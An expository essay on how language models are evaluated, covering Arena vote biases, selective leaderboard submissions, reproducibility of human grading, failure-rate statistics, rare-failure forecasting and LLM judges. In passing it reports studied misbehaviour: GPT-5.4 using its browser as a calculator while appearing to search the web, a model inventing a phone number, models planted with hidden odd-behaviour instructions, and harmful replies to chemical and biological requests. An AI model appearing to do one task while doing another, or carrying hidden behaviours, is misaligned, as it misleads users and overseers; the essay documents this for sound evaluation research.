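*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of which visible features attract votes. On its website, 779 people submitted their own data and cast 2,038 votes on complete analyses by pairs of unnamed models. The researchers gave 500 of these pairs of analyses to three LLM judges. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the longer report 11.3% more often. The judges emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support more than users did.

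The users may have been right. They knew what they needed the analysis for, and a report with more charts may be more useful. A statistician would have to check the same reports to find out whether the charts distracted users from errors.

Voters also differ from each other. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed votes from a set of about 136,000 that Arena collected between April and July 2025. For some pairs of models, which model voters preferred depended on the language they wrote in. A single overall ranking doesn't show these differences, and it can change if more speakers of one language vote.

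#### How companies can inflate their position

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena allowed a small group of companies to test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

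Expert grading has the same weakness if a company can commission several evaluations and publish the most flattering one. Companies may also tune a model to Arena itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become too closely fitted to the subjects and formats popular there.

#### Standards that rise over time

People may also become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the average share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

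Voters were judging both models more harshly, but in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

New voters with higher standards explain only part of the change, because individual voters also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. They also didn't have the text of the prompts, so they could only use labels such as language and difficulty to check whether people had started asking harder questions. The increase remained after they accounted for these labels.

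Expert graders have also seen better models over the past two years, so their standards may be rising. If so, a pass rate from January and one from December may differ even if the models are equally good. This is a particular problem for EuroExec, because Arnal and colleagues expect adding new models to become harder as they lose access to the original experts.

As with criteria drift, evaluators can detect the change by mixing in old answers without their labels, and then adjust the new scores. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this adjustment, estimating each month's change from the votes on other models. It reduced the average model's increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

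### Repeating an evaluation with new people

The most direct way to check an evaluation is to repeat it with new graders. Belz, Thomson and colleagues report in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers in language technology almost never do this. The ReproHum project set out to change that by having about 20 laboratories rerun published human evaluations. Most of the systems in these studies are much simpler than current chatbots, but the graders' tasks are similar.

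#### Mistakes in running the experiments

In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) found at least one flaw in each of the six experiments that the project selected for its first phase. In one experiment, the program that counted errors kept only the last error in each sentence, so its totals were too low. Another made participants type their scores as a comma-separated list, and some entered two scores for a text with three sentences.

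A published script would have shown graders one system's output twice and left out another system's. The researchers who wrote it said they introduced the error only after the experiment, while documenting the code.

In another experiment, the researchers discarded ratings too far from the median. Their cutoff was a third of the usual one, so they threw out many ordinary disagreements and made the graders seem much more consistent than they were. Thomson and colleagues recommend deciding on such exclusions in advance, running a pilot, and having a second researcher check the code.

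Only 13% of the researchers the project contacted were able and willing to provide the information needed to repeat their work, so the six experiments aren't a representative sample. But there is little reason to think that the studies nobody could check have fewer mistakes.

#### What happened in the repeats

Some results changed completely and others hardly at all, as Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report:

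| What people judged | Graders in each study | Original result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether definitions by three systems contained errors | 2 | 16%, 33% and 67% had errors | 57%, 51% and 54% |
| How well six sources of rewritten sentences kept the meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | The top source scored 90.3 | The same source scored 45.8 and came last |
| Which of four summaries was the most informative, and which the least | 7 | 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 | 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 |

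In the study of definitions, the system that ranked best in the original evaluation had the most errors in the repeat. Belz and colleagues also gave this task to language models, which ranked the three systems in the same order as the original evaluation. Belz and colleagues conclude from this that the original result is probably closer to the truth, but the models and the original graders may have missed the same errors.

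Small groups of graders can also produce reproducible results. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated a study in which three graders ranked three explanations of a fact-check for each of 40 claims. The repeat also had three graders. Its scores differed slightly, but the main conclusions were the same.

Belz and colleagues combined 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations from three years and measured how much the scores varied between runs, as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They consider values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. In 13 of the 14 cases with at least seven graders, the value was below 23. Evaluations that asked people to compare outputs averaged 16.4, while those that asked for a direct rating averaged 23.1. The two worst results came from studies that asked people to count things in a text.

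These patterns match the Arena votes, where comparisons were also more stable than absolute verdicts. But nobody assigned the designs at random. Belz and colleagues also found that mentally demanding evaluations tended to be harder to reproduce, and researchers may use large groups mainly for simple tasks. The figures therefore can't show how much adding graders would improve a difficult evaluation.

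EuroExec shares some features with the evaluations that did well, including rankings and a large number of experts overall. But it also asks for complex judgements and has only two graders per answer. A new group of experts could regrade 100 of its questions, with one expert per question, in about 500 hours, an eighth of the original effort. This would show whether the models' ranking and pass rates depend on the 47 people who produced them.

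## What a given number of hours can and cannot show

One documented failure is enough to prove that a model can fail in that way, however hard the tester had to look for it. The log of the agent that published an iPhone app, for example, is proof that Claude Opus 4.6 can make up a phone number. To work out how often the model invents details, testers need a defined sample, which means they can say which tasks or conversations they chose from and how they chose them.

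Neither a search for failures nor a hand-picked set of transcripts can show how often a model fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same point about automated attacks on models. They therefore first define a set of possible prompts, which a program assembles from a second language model's vocabulary, and then estimate how often these prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive replies. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in everyday use.

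In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well a random sample of conversations and a set of prompts chosen for difficulty predicted a new model's misbehaviour. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the model's release. For categories of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance.

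An estimate from a random sample can still be badly wrong if the test conditions differ from real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their simulation and the live product. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

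Testers outside OpenAI can sample from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 minus the chance that every session is clean:

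chance of seeing the failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of appearing in 100 sessions. More than a third of testers who did that much work would never see it. The table gives further illustrative values:

| Failure rate | Chance in 20 sessions | Chance in 100 sessions | Chance in 400 sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance |
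|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 2,995 |

Bach's team allowed 90 minutes for a session, so 299 sessions would take about 450 hours. Hours matter only because they limit the number of separate tries. A tester gets dozens of chances in one session to see a fault that can occur in any reply, but only one chance a week to see a fault that occurs only near the end of a week-long agent run. Testers should therefore report how many tries they made as well as how long they spent.

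The formula also assumes that testers recognise the failure when it happens. Someone who overlooks half the cases of a 1% failure will need 598 sessions instead of 299.

### What clean sessions rule out

Surgeons have a similar problem when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of what is often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

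The rule comes from using the detection formula to find the failure rate p at which n clean sessions have a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3.

400 sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/400 = 0.75%. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would fail 7,500 times a day. Arnal and colleagues consider 150 questions more than enough to rank six models, but 150 questions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

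Large automated samples can set a much lower limit on the failure rate, but they can still miss very rare failures. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean conversations would lower the limit to 0.003%, about the lowest rate at which Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. They note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. By the detection formula, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

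### When sessions resemble each other

Both formulas treat every session as a fresh draw. In practice, a tester who likes legal questions will ask a lot of them, and will tend to phrase them in the same way. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of sessions by a factor that depends on how similar one person's sessions are:

equivalent independent sessions = total sessions / (1 + (sessions per tester − 1) × correlation)

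The correlation is 0 if one of a tester's results doesn't help predict that tester's other results, and 1 if all of a tester's sessions turn out the same. Suppose 10 testers do 40 sessions each and the correlation is 0.1. The 400 sessions then give as much information as 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 82, independent ones. If none of them showed a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate by the rule of three would be roughly 3.7%, compared with 0.75% if all 400 were independent.

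Adding testers helps more than adding hours. With the same correlation, 40 testers doing 10 sessions each would be equivalent to about 211 independent sessions, but the original 10 testers could never exceed 100, however long they worked. A single tester could never exceed 10, which is one reason to be wary of the 400-hour comparison of chatbots posted on Reddit. The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, but a team can estimate the actual value from its own data once several testers have recorded some failures.

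Repeating one prompt many times creates a similar problem, because the result may apply only to that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

However, trying each prompt only once can make a model look safer than it is. Angell and colleagues gave small open models 313 harmful requests. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers collected 10,000 replies to each request with randomness on, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

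Some of that increase may come from mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and the model gave 10,000 harmless replies to each request, the judge would still flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The actual judge is probably more accurate than that, since it flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

### Estimating the failure types nobody has found

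Testers also want to know how many kinds of failure they have missed. Ecologists face a similar question when they survey rainforest insects. If they keep finding species that they catch only once, they have probably missed many others. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

#### From one log

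The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type:

chance of a new type = types seen once / failures logged

If a log contains 60 failures of 12 types, and four of those types occurred only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is 4/60, or about 7%.

A second formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of types:

total types = types found + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

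If two of the 12 types occurred exactly twice, the estimate is 12 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 16. The testers have then found 12 of an estimated 16 types, or 75%, even though about 93% of the model's failures belong to types they already know. The missing types are rare, but one of them may be the most harmful.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-handling program, and counted the different paths inputs took through the code. Coverage was 77.6% after 12 hours and 97.7% after a day, according to the Chao1 estimator. Six more days added only two percentage points, so someone watching the estimate could reasonably have stopped after the first day.

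A log of 60 failures gives a much less stable estimate than a fuzzer's millions of inputs. If one of the two types seen twice had turned up only once, the estimate would have been about 24 instead of 16. If one of the types seen once had turned up again, it would have been between 13 and 14. Mislabelling has a similar effect, because a known failure recorded under a new name is counted as a type seen once.

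The estimates can also change which model seems to have more failure types. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) saw a similar change in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 and Qwen2.5-7B only 444, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,162. The researchers used a smoothed version of Good-Turing because the plain version is very unstable when used to project far beyond the data.

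#### From two testers

Two people who test the same model separately can compare their lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch:

total types = first tester's types × second tester's types / types in common

Suppose one tester finds 20 types and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second tester found half of the first tester's types. If the second tester also found half of all the types, there are 30 in total. Together the two testers have found 25, so five have not been found.

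The testers have to work independently. If they divide the subjects between them, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. If they swap tips, it will be too low.

#### Why the estimates are usually too low

Even independent testers tend to find the same failures, because some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a model has 20 obvious failure types, each of which a tester has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones with a 10% chance each. Two testers will each find about 20 types, and about 16 of these will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, although the real number is 40.

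Shared blind spots make this worse. Two testers who write only in English will miss every failure that occurs only in Japanese, and their lists will contain no evidence that those failures exist. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers. If a fuzzer creates only valid files, the estimate covers only what valid files can reveal.

In software inspection, several people look for faults in the same document or code. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates of the number of defects with the actual number and found that, as expected, the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved the estimates by adding a correction based on past experience. Another option is a model that allows some faults to be easier to find than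 others. Most of the evaluations reviewed by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* recommend this kind of model.

Chao1 has the same tendency. Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that the inequality behind it gives a lower bound. Testers who estimate 16 types should therefore say "probably at least 16".

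The formulas also assume that the chance of finding each type stays the same, but it can change when testers adapt to what a model does. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiment adapted too, by building new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new parts of the program. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Human testers can change direction just as abruptly. A team that wants a usable estimate could reserve some sessions for randomly chosen tasks and apply the formulas only to those.

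### The dispute over five users

Designers of websites and software have argued for decades about how many people they need to test a product. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 studies in which users or specialists tried out an interface. They found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

problems found = total problems × (1 − (1 − λ)^number of people)

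This is the detection formula with people in place of sessions, and λ is the chance that one person reveals an average problem. Across the studies λ averaged 0.31, so five people would find about 84% of the problems. The popular claim that five users find 85% comes from this result. But λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five people would find anywhere from 47% to 99%.

In Nielsen and Landauer's example of a medium-sized project, the ratio of benefit to cost was highest with four evaluations, but further ones were worth paying for up to the sixteenth. They did not conclude that everyone should stop at five. Nielsen (2000) later recommended three or four users from each group when a product has two distinct groups of users.

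The best-known challenge came from Spool and Schroeder in 2001. Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough* describes a test by Spool's company in which 18 people bought CDs from an online music shop. They ran into 247 obstacles, and each new user revealed more than five new ones. The company estimated that the site had over 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests.

Perfetti reports that the first five users found 35% of the problems. This probably means 35% of the 247 problems that all 18 users found, because 35% of the estimated 600 would leave only 37 for the other 13 users to find. If so, the first five found about 14% of the estimated total.

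Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. A team that tests only five users can't tell whether it got a good group or a bad one.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. An article in the SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) points out that traditional studies gave everyone well-defined tasks. In the music shop, people looked for whatever they wanted to buy, so no two took the same route. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* adds that the 85% applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users on the given tasks. Five users have a 23% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of users.

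An average λ can also hide big differences between problems. Suppose half the problems have a 60% chance of showing up with each user and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is still 31%, but five users will find only 54% of the problems.

Testing a chatbot is more like testing the music shop, since people can ask it almost anything. Five testers make a sensible first round if the developer plans to fix what they find and then test again, but they can't show that few problems remain. In the largest product Nielsen and Landauer studied, a set of office programs, 76 of the 145 known problems affected only one of the 15 users. A team testing a chatbot can keep the same count and add testers as long as each one brings many new failure types.

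### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes predict a rare failure before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing the failure. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 usually looks safe in a single try, but it is more worrying than one the model refuses every time.

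The researchers estimate this probability for every prompt in a small test and look at the ten highest values. The highest probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so they can extend the trend to a larger number of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts produced the failure once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 produced it once in 100, the trend would predict that the worst of 10,000 produces it once in 10.

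In the main experiment, a language model wrote prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large.

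The method is useful because testers can write a few hundred realistic prompts, have a program run each one hundreds of times, and then read the replies that look bad. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues collected up to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their predictions of when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time.

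Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can estimate how often it gives harmful replies from fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful replies more readily, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely in the original. The estimate for the original model is 10% divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

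Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of extreme results using only a model's replies. They find the prompts with the most extreme results, try similar prompts, and repeat the process with a stricter threshold. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three thresholds, the probability of passing all three is one in 1,000. The estimate can take as few as 200 tries, but it applies only to the artificial set of prompts.

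A forecast also depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. A popular chatbot receives billions of prompts, some from people looking for new ways around its safeguards.

### Selective reports and changing models

Publishing only the best of several tests can distort reported failure rates as well as Arena rankings. Suppose a model fails in 5% of sessions and a company runs ten separate rounds of 30 sessions. Each round has a 21% chance of having no failures, so there is a 91% chance that at least one round has none. The company could publish only that round and truthfully report 30 sessions without a failure.

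Screenshots posted by users lead to the opposite error, because users rarely post ordinary answers. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 could produce ten alarming screenshots from a million conversations. Those screenshots would prove that the fault exists, but readers could not tell from them how common it is.

The decision to stop testing can also distort an estimated failure rate. If testers stop at their first failure and divide one by the number of sessions, their estimates will average 4.7% when the true rate is 1%, because a few testers hit the failure almost immediately. Choosing the number of sessions in advance avoids this.

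Readers can correct for some of these problems only if they know what the testers left out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of exercises in which people try to make a model misbehave, found no standard way of reporting the results. A useful report would list every round, its purpose, the number of sessions and the rule for stopping. Williams and colleagues registered their three hypotheses before checking them, so readers can see that the data did not support one of them.

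Updates to the model during testing can also make the overall failure rate misleading. If a model fails in 4% of the first 200 sessions and an update then fixes the fault, the rate over 400 sessions is 2%, which is true of neither version. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain part of this.

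Testers should therefore count sessions separately for each version, even though this weakens their evidence. If only the last 100 of 400 clean sessions used the current version, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. The other 300 sessions help only if the testers have reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

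## Where automated judges, simulated users and auditing agents can stand in

Expert grading can take thousands of hours, as it did for EuroExec, and so can a search for rare failures. Few teams have the resources for either, so many teams give part of the work to other language models. An LLM judge can grade the answers, a simulated user can hold the conversation, and an auditing agent can search for failures.

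### What automation makes affordable

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had each model attempt 220 professional tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time, or less if experts ranked several models' work together.

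*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, while an LLM judge did it for about $66. Even at ten hours each, experts would have needed 6,460 hours to grade the project's 646 runs, while the judge would have cost about $43,000.

Automation also saves a lot of time on test conversations. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, writes test scenarios and runs them. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test 16 models for four kinds of misbehaviour, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and misbehaviour. They designed and generated these tests, 19,200 conversations in all, in only a few days. A person who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need 3,200 hours.

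A program can also send exactly the same messages to ten models, or to next year's model. Human testers are less consistent, because they learn from each session and their standards may rise. Companies also use automated testing to check their safeguards against deliberate misuse.

### Checking a judge against experts

Before using an automated judge, a team needs a set of answers that several experts have graded independently. It should keep this set separate from the examples it uses to write the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on the same examples will look more accurate than it is. The team can then compare how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree. If two experts agree on only 70% of the answers, it makes little sense to require the judge to agree with an expert on 95%.

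OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a verdict as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Two graders who tossed coins would score 50%, so the automated grader was 15.7 points better than chance and the experts were 20.8 points better. The five-point gap is fairly large relative to those margins.

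Average agreement also depends on which models the graders are judging. If a weak model loses to the professional 80% of the time, a grader that always picks the professional will match 80% of the experts' verdicts without reading anything. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models. A team should report agreement separately for the strongest models, since those are usually the ones it wants to compare.

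The GDPval grader did worse at grading work by capable OpenAI models, which may mean it is biased towards models from its own family. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or programming languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a wider gap in two health professions. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

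| Field | Two experts agreed | GPT-4 agreed with experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

The experts' explanations show why they disagreed with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could easily follow. One psychologist also objected strongly to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, and GPT-4 generally failed to flag harmful advice of this kind.

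Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helped by four points in each field, which is only one question out of 25. The same instruction reduced agreement about clarity in mental health from 70% to 40%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but the explanations suggest what to check in a new one.

#### A test for replacing a human grader

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with experts into a pass-or-fail test. At least three people must grade the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining graders. A tie counts in favour of both.

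Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to do slightly worse. The allowance is 0.1 when the judge is compared with crowd workers, 0.15 with trained graders and 0.2 with experts. The judge passes if it is reliably within the allowance for at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge is closer on 15 items out of 100, an expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge does at least as well as the expert on 80% of the items, and the expert at least as well as the judge on 85%, so the judge trails by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the test allows a gap of 0.2, the judge is 2.5 standard errors inside the limit, which is enough to win against this expert, but with an allowance of 0.1 it is less than one standard error inside, which isn't enough.

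The allowance is therefore largest where the graders know the most. That is reasonable for a team that wants to save money, but a hospital might want the smallest allowance where the graders are medical experts.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one judge passed with at least one prompting method. But results could vary within a single task. On pictures of skin lesions, every judge tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

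*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for cases where different people grade different items. A program repeatedly draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how the panel's agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than 10%. If the people's agreement is 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel's agreement can fall no lower than 0.67.

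Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed (35%). With the best prompting method for each judge, the figure rose to 95 (47%), though choosing the best of several methods on the same data somewhat inflates the result. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness, where agreement among the people was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 at best when a judge replaced one of them. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict.

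One dataset has known correct answers, so it can show whether the test picks good judges. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of those nine passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that random answers could start to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs.

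#### Results from specialist fields in 2026

Current automated judges sometimes agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. EuroExec's judge also agreed with experts slightly more than they agreed with each other. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43. But GPT-6 Astra had generated all 72 ideas, so this sample can't show whether it would prefer its own ideas to another model's.

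LLM judges can also agree with experts more closely than lay people do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examines the emotional support that language models offer. On three qualities of the replies, the LLM judges' agreement (kappa) with the average of two experts was 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay people's average ratings. The two experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. An average is steadier than one person's rating, so these figures don't prove that the judges were better than an individual expert.

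The way agreement is counted can greatly change how well a judge appears to match experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first figure is higher because when several experts disagree, almost any verdict will match at least one of theirs.

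An automated judge can also agree well with an expert overall but poorly on the criterion that matters most. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an automated judge's overall scores for patent drafts correlated at 0.717 with a patent attorney's. For the strength of the claims, which determine what a patent protects, the correlation was only 0.103. The judge's scores for claims were close to the attorney's on average, but they barely helped tell stronger claims from weaker ones.

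Adding more model judges may not reveal a real disagreement between experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 graders gave similar scores on ten answers. On the other five, where the grading rules left room for interpretation, one examiner disagreed with the other two. Most of the models scored close to the majority, and none reproduced the minority reading.

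#### Testing the judge on the right kind of work

An automated judge that grades people's work well may not grade AI work well. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed the alternative annotator test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. The correlation for whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The study had few human reviewers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

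In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) checked their grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 projects by university students, then used it to grade projects by seven AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 85%. Because a Claude grader might favour a Claude model, they repeated the check with GPT-5.2 and got consistent results. But the students' projects contained no work by Claude, so repeating the check could not show whether the Claude grader favoured such work. Having experts and both graders mark some of the AI projects would be a better check.

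A team can test for the most common biases separately:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The judge favours its own family | Compare its scores with experts' scores separately for each developer's models |
| It favours long answers | Give it a short answer and a padded version with the same content |
| It favours the answer in a particular position | Swap the two answers and count how often the verdict changes |
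| Its scores depend on luck | Have it grade the same answers several times |

A judge can give repeatable scores without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

#### Using experts to correct a judge

A team doesn't have to choose between a judge and experts. It can have the judge grade everything, ask experts to regrade a random sample, and adjust the result for the difference:

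corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (experts' score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge passes 72 and the experts pass 60. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 12 points higher than the experts', so the corrected pass rate for all 1,000 is 70 − 12 = 58%.

How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 16 of the 100 answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the experts' 100 grades alone. If the judge had passed 64 of those answers and disagreed with the experts on only four, the standard error would be about 2.4 points. Experts alone would need about 400 grades to match that precision.

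### Simulated users

Unlike a judge's mistakes, which affect only the score, a simulated user's behaviour affects what the tested model does. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiments, for example, were more cooperative than many real people.

The result can depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues gave some models hidden instructions to behave oddly, then tried four models as the simulated user. One odd behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the user, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher for this behaviour than the normal model, on a scale of 1 to 10. With the other simulated users, the difference was about 6 points. A team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the hidden instruction had almost no effect.

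Models also differ in the questions they predict users will ask. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model tested. Running thousands of simulated conversations doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the same model plays the user in every one.

One compromise is to replay messages that real people have already sent, as OpenAI's researchers did with ChatGPT conversations. The test then includes real users' vague wording and odd requests, but it can cover only one reply at a time because the user isn't there to react to the new answer.

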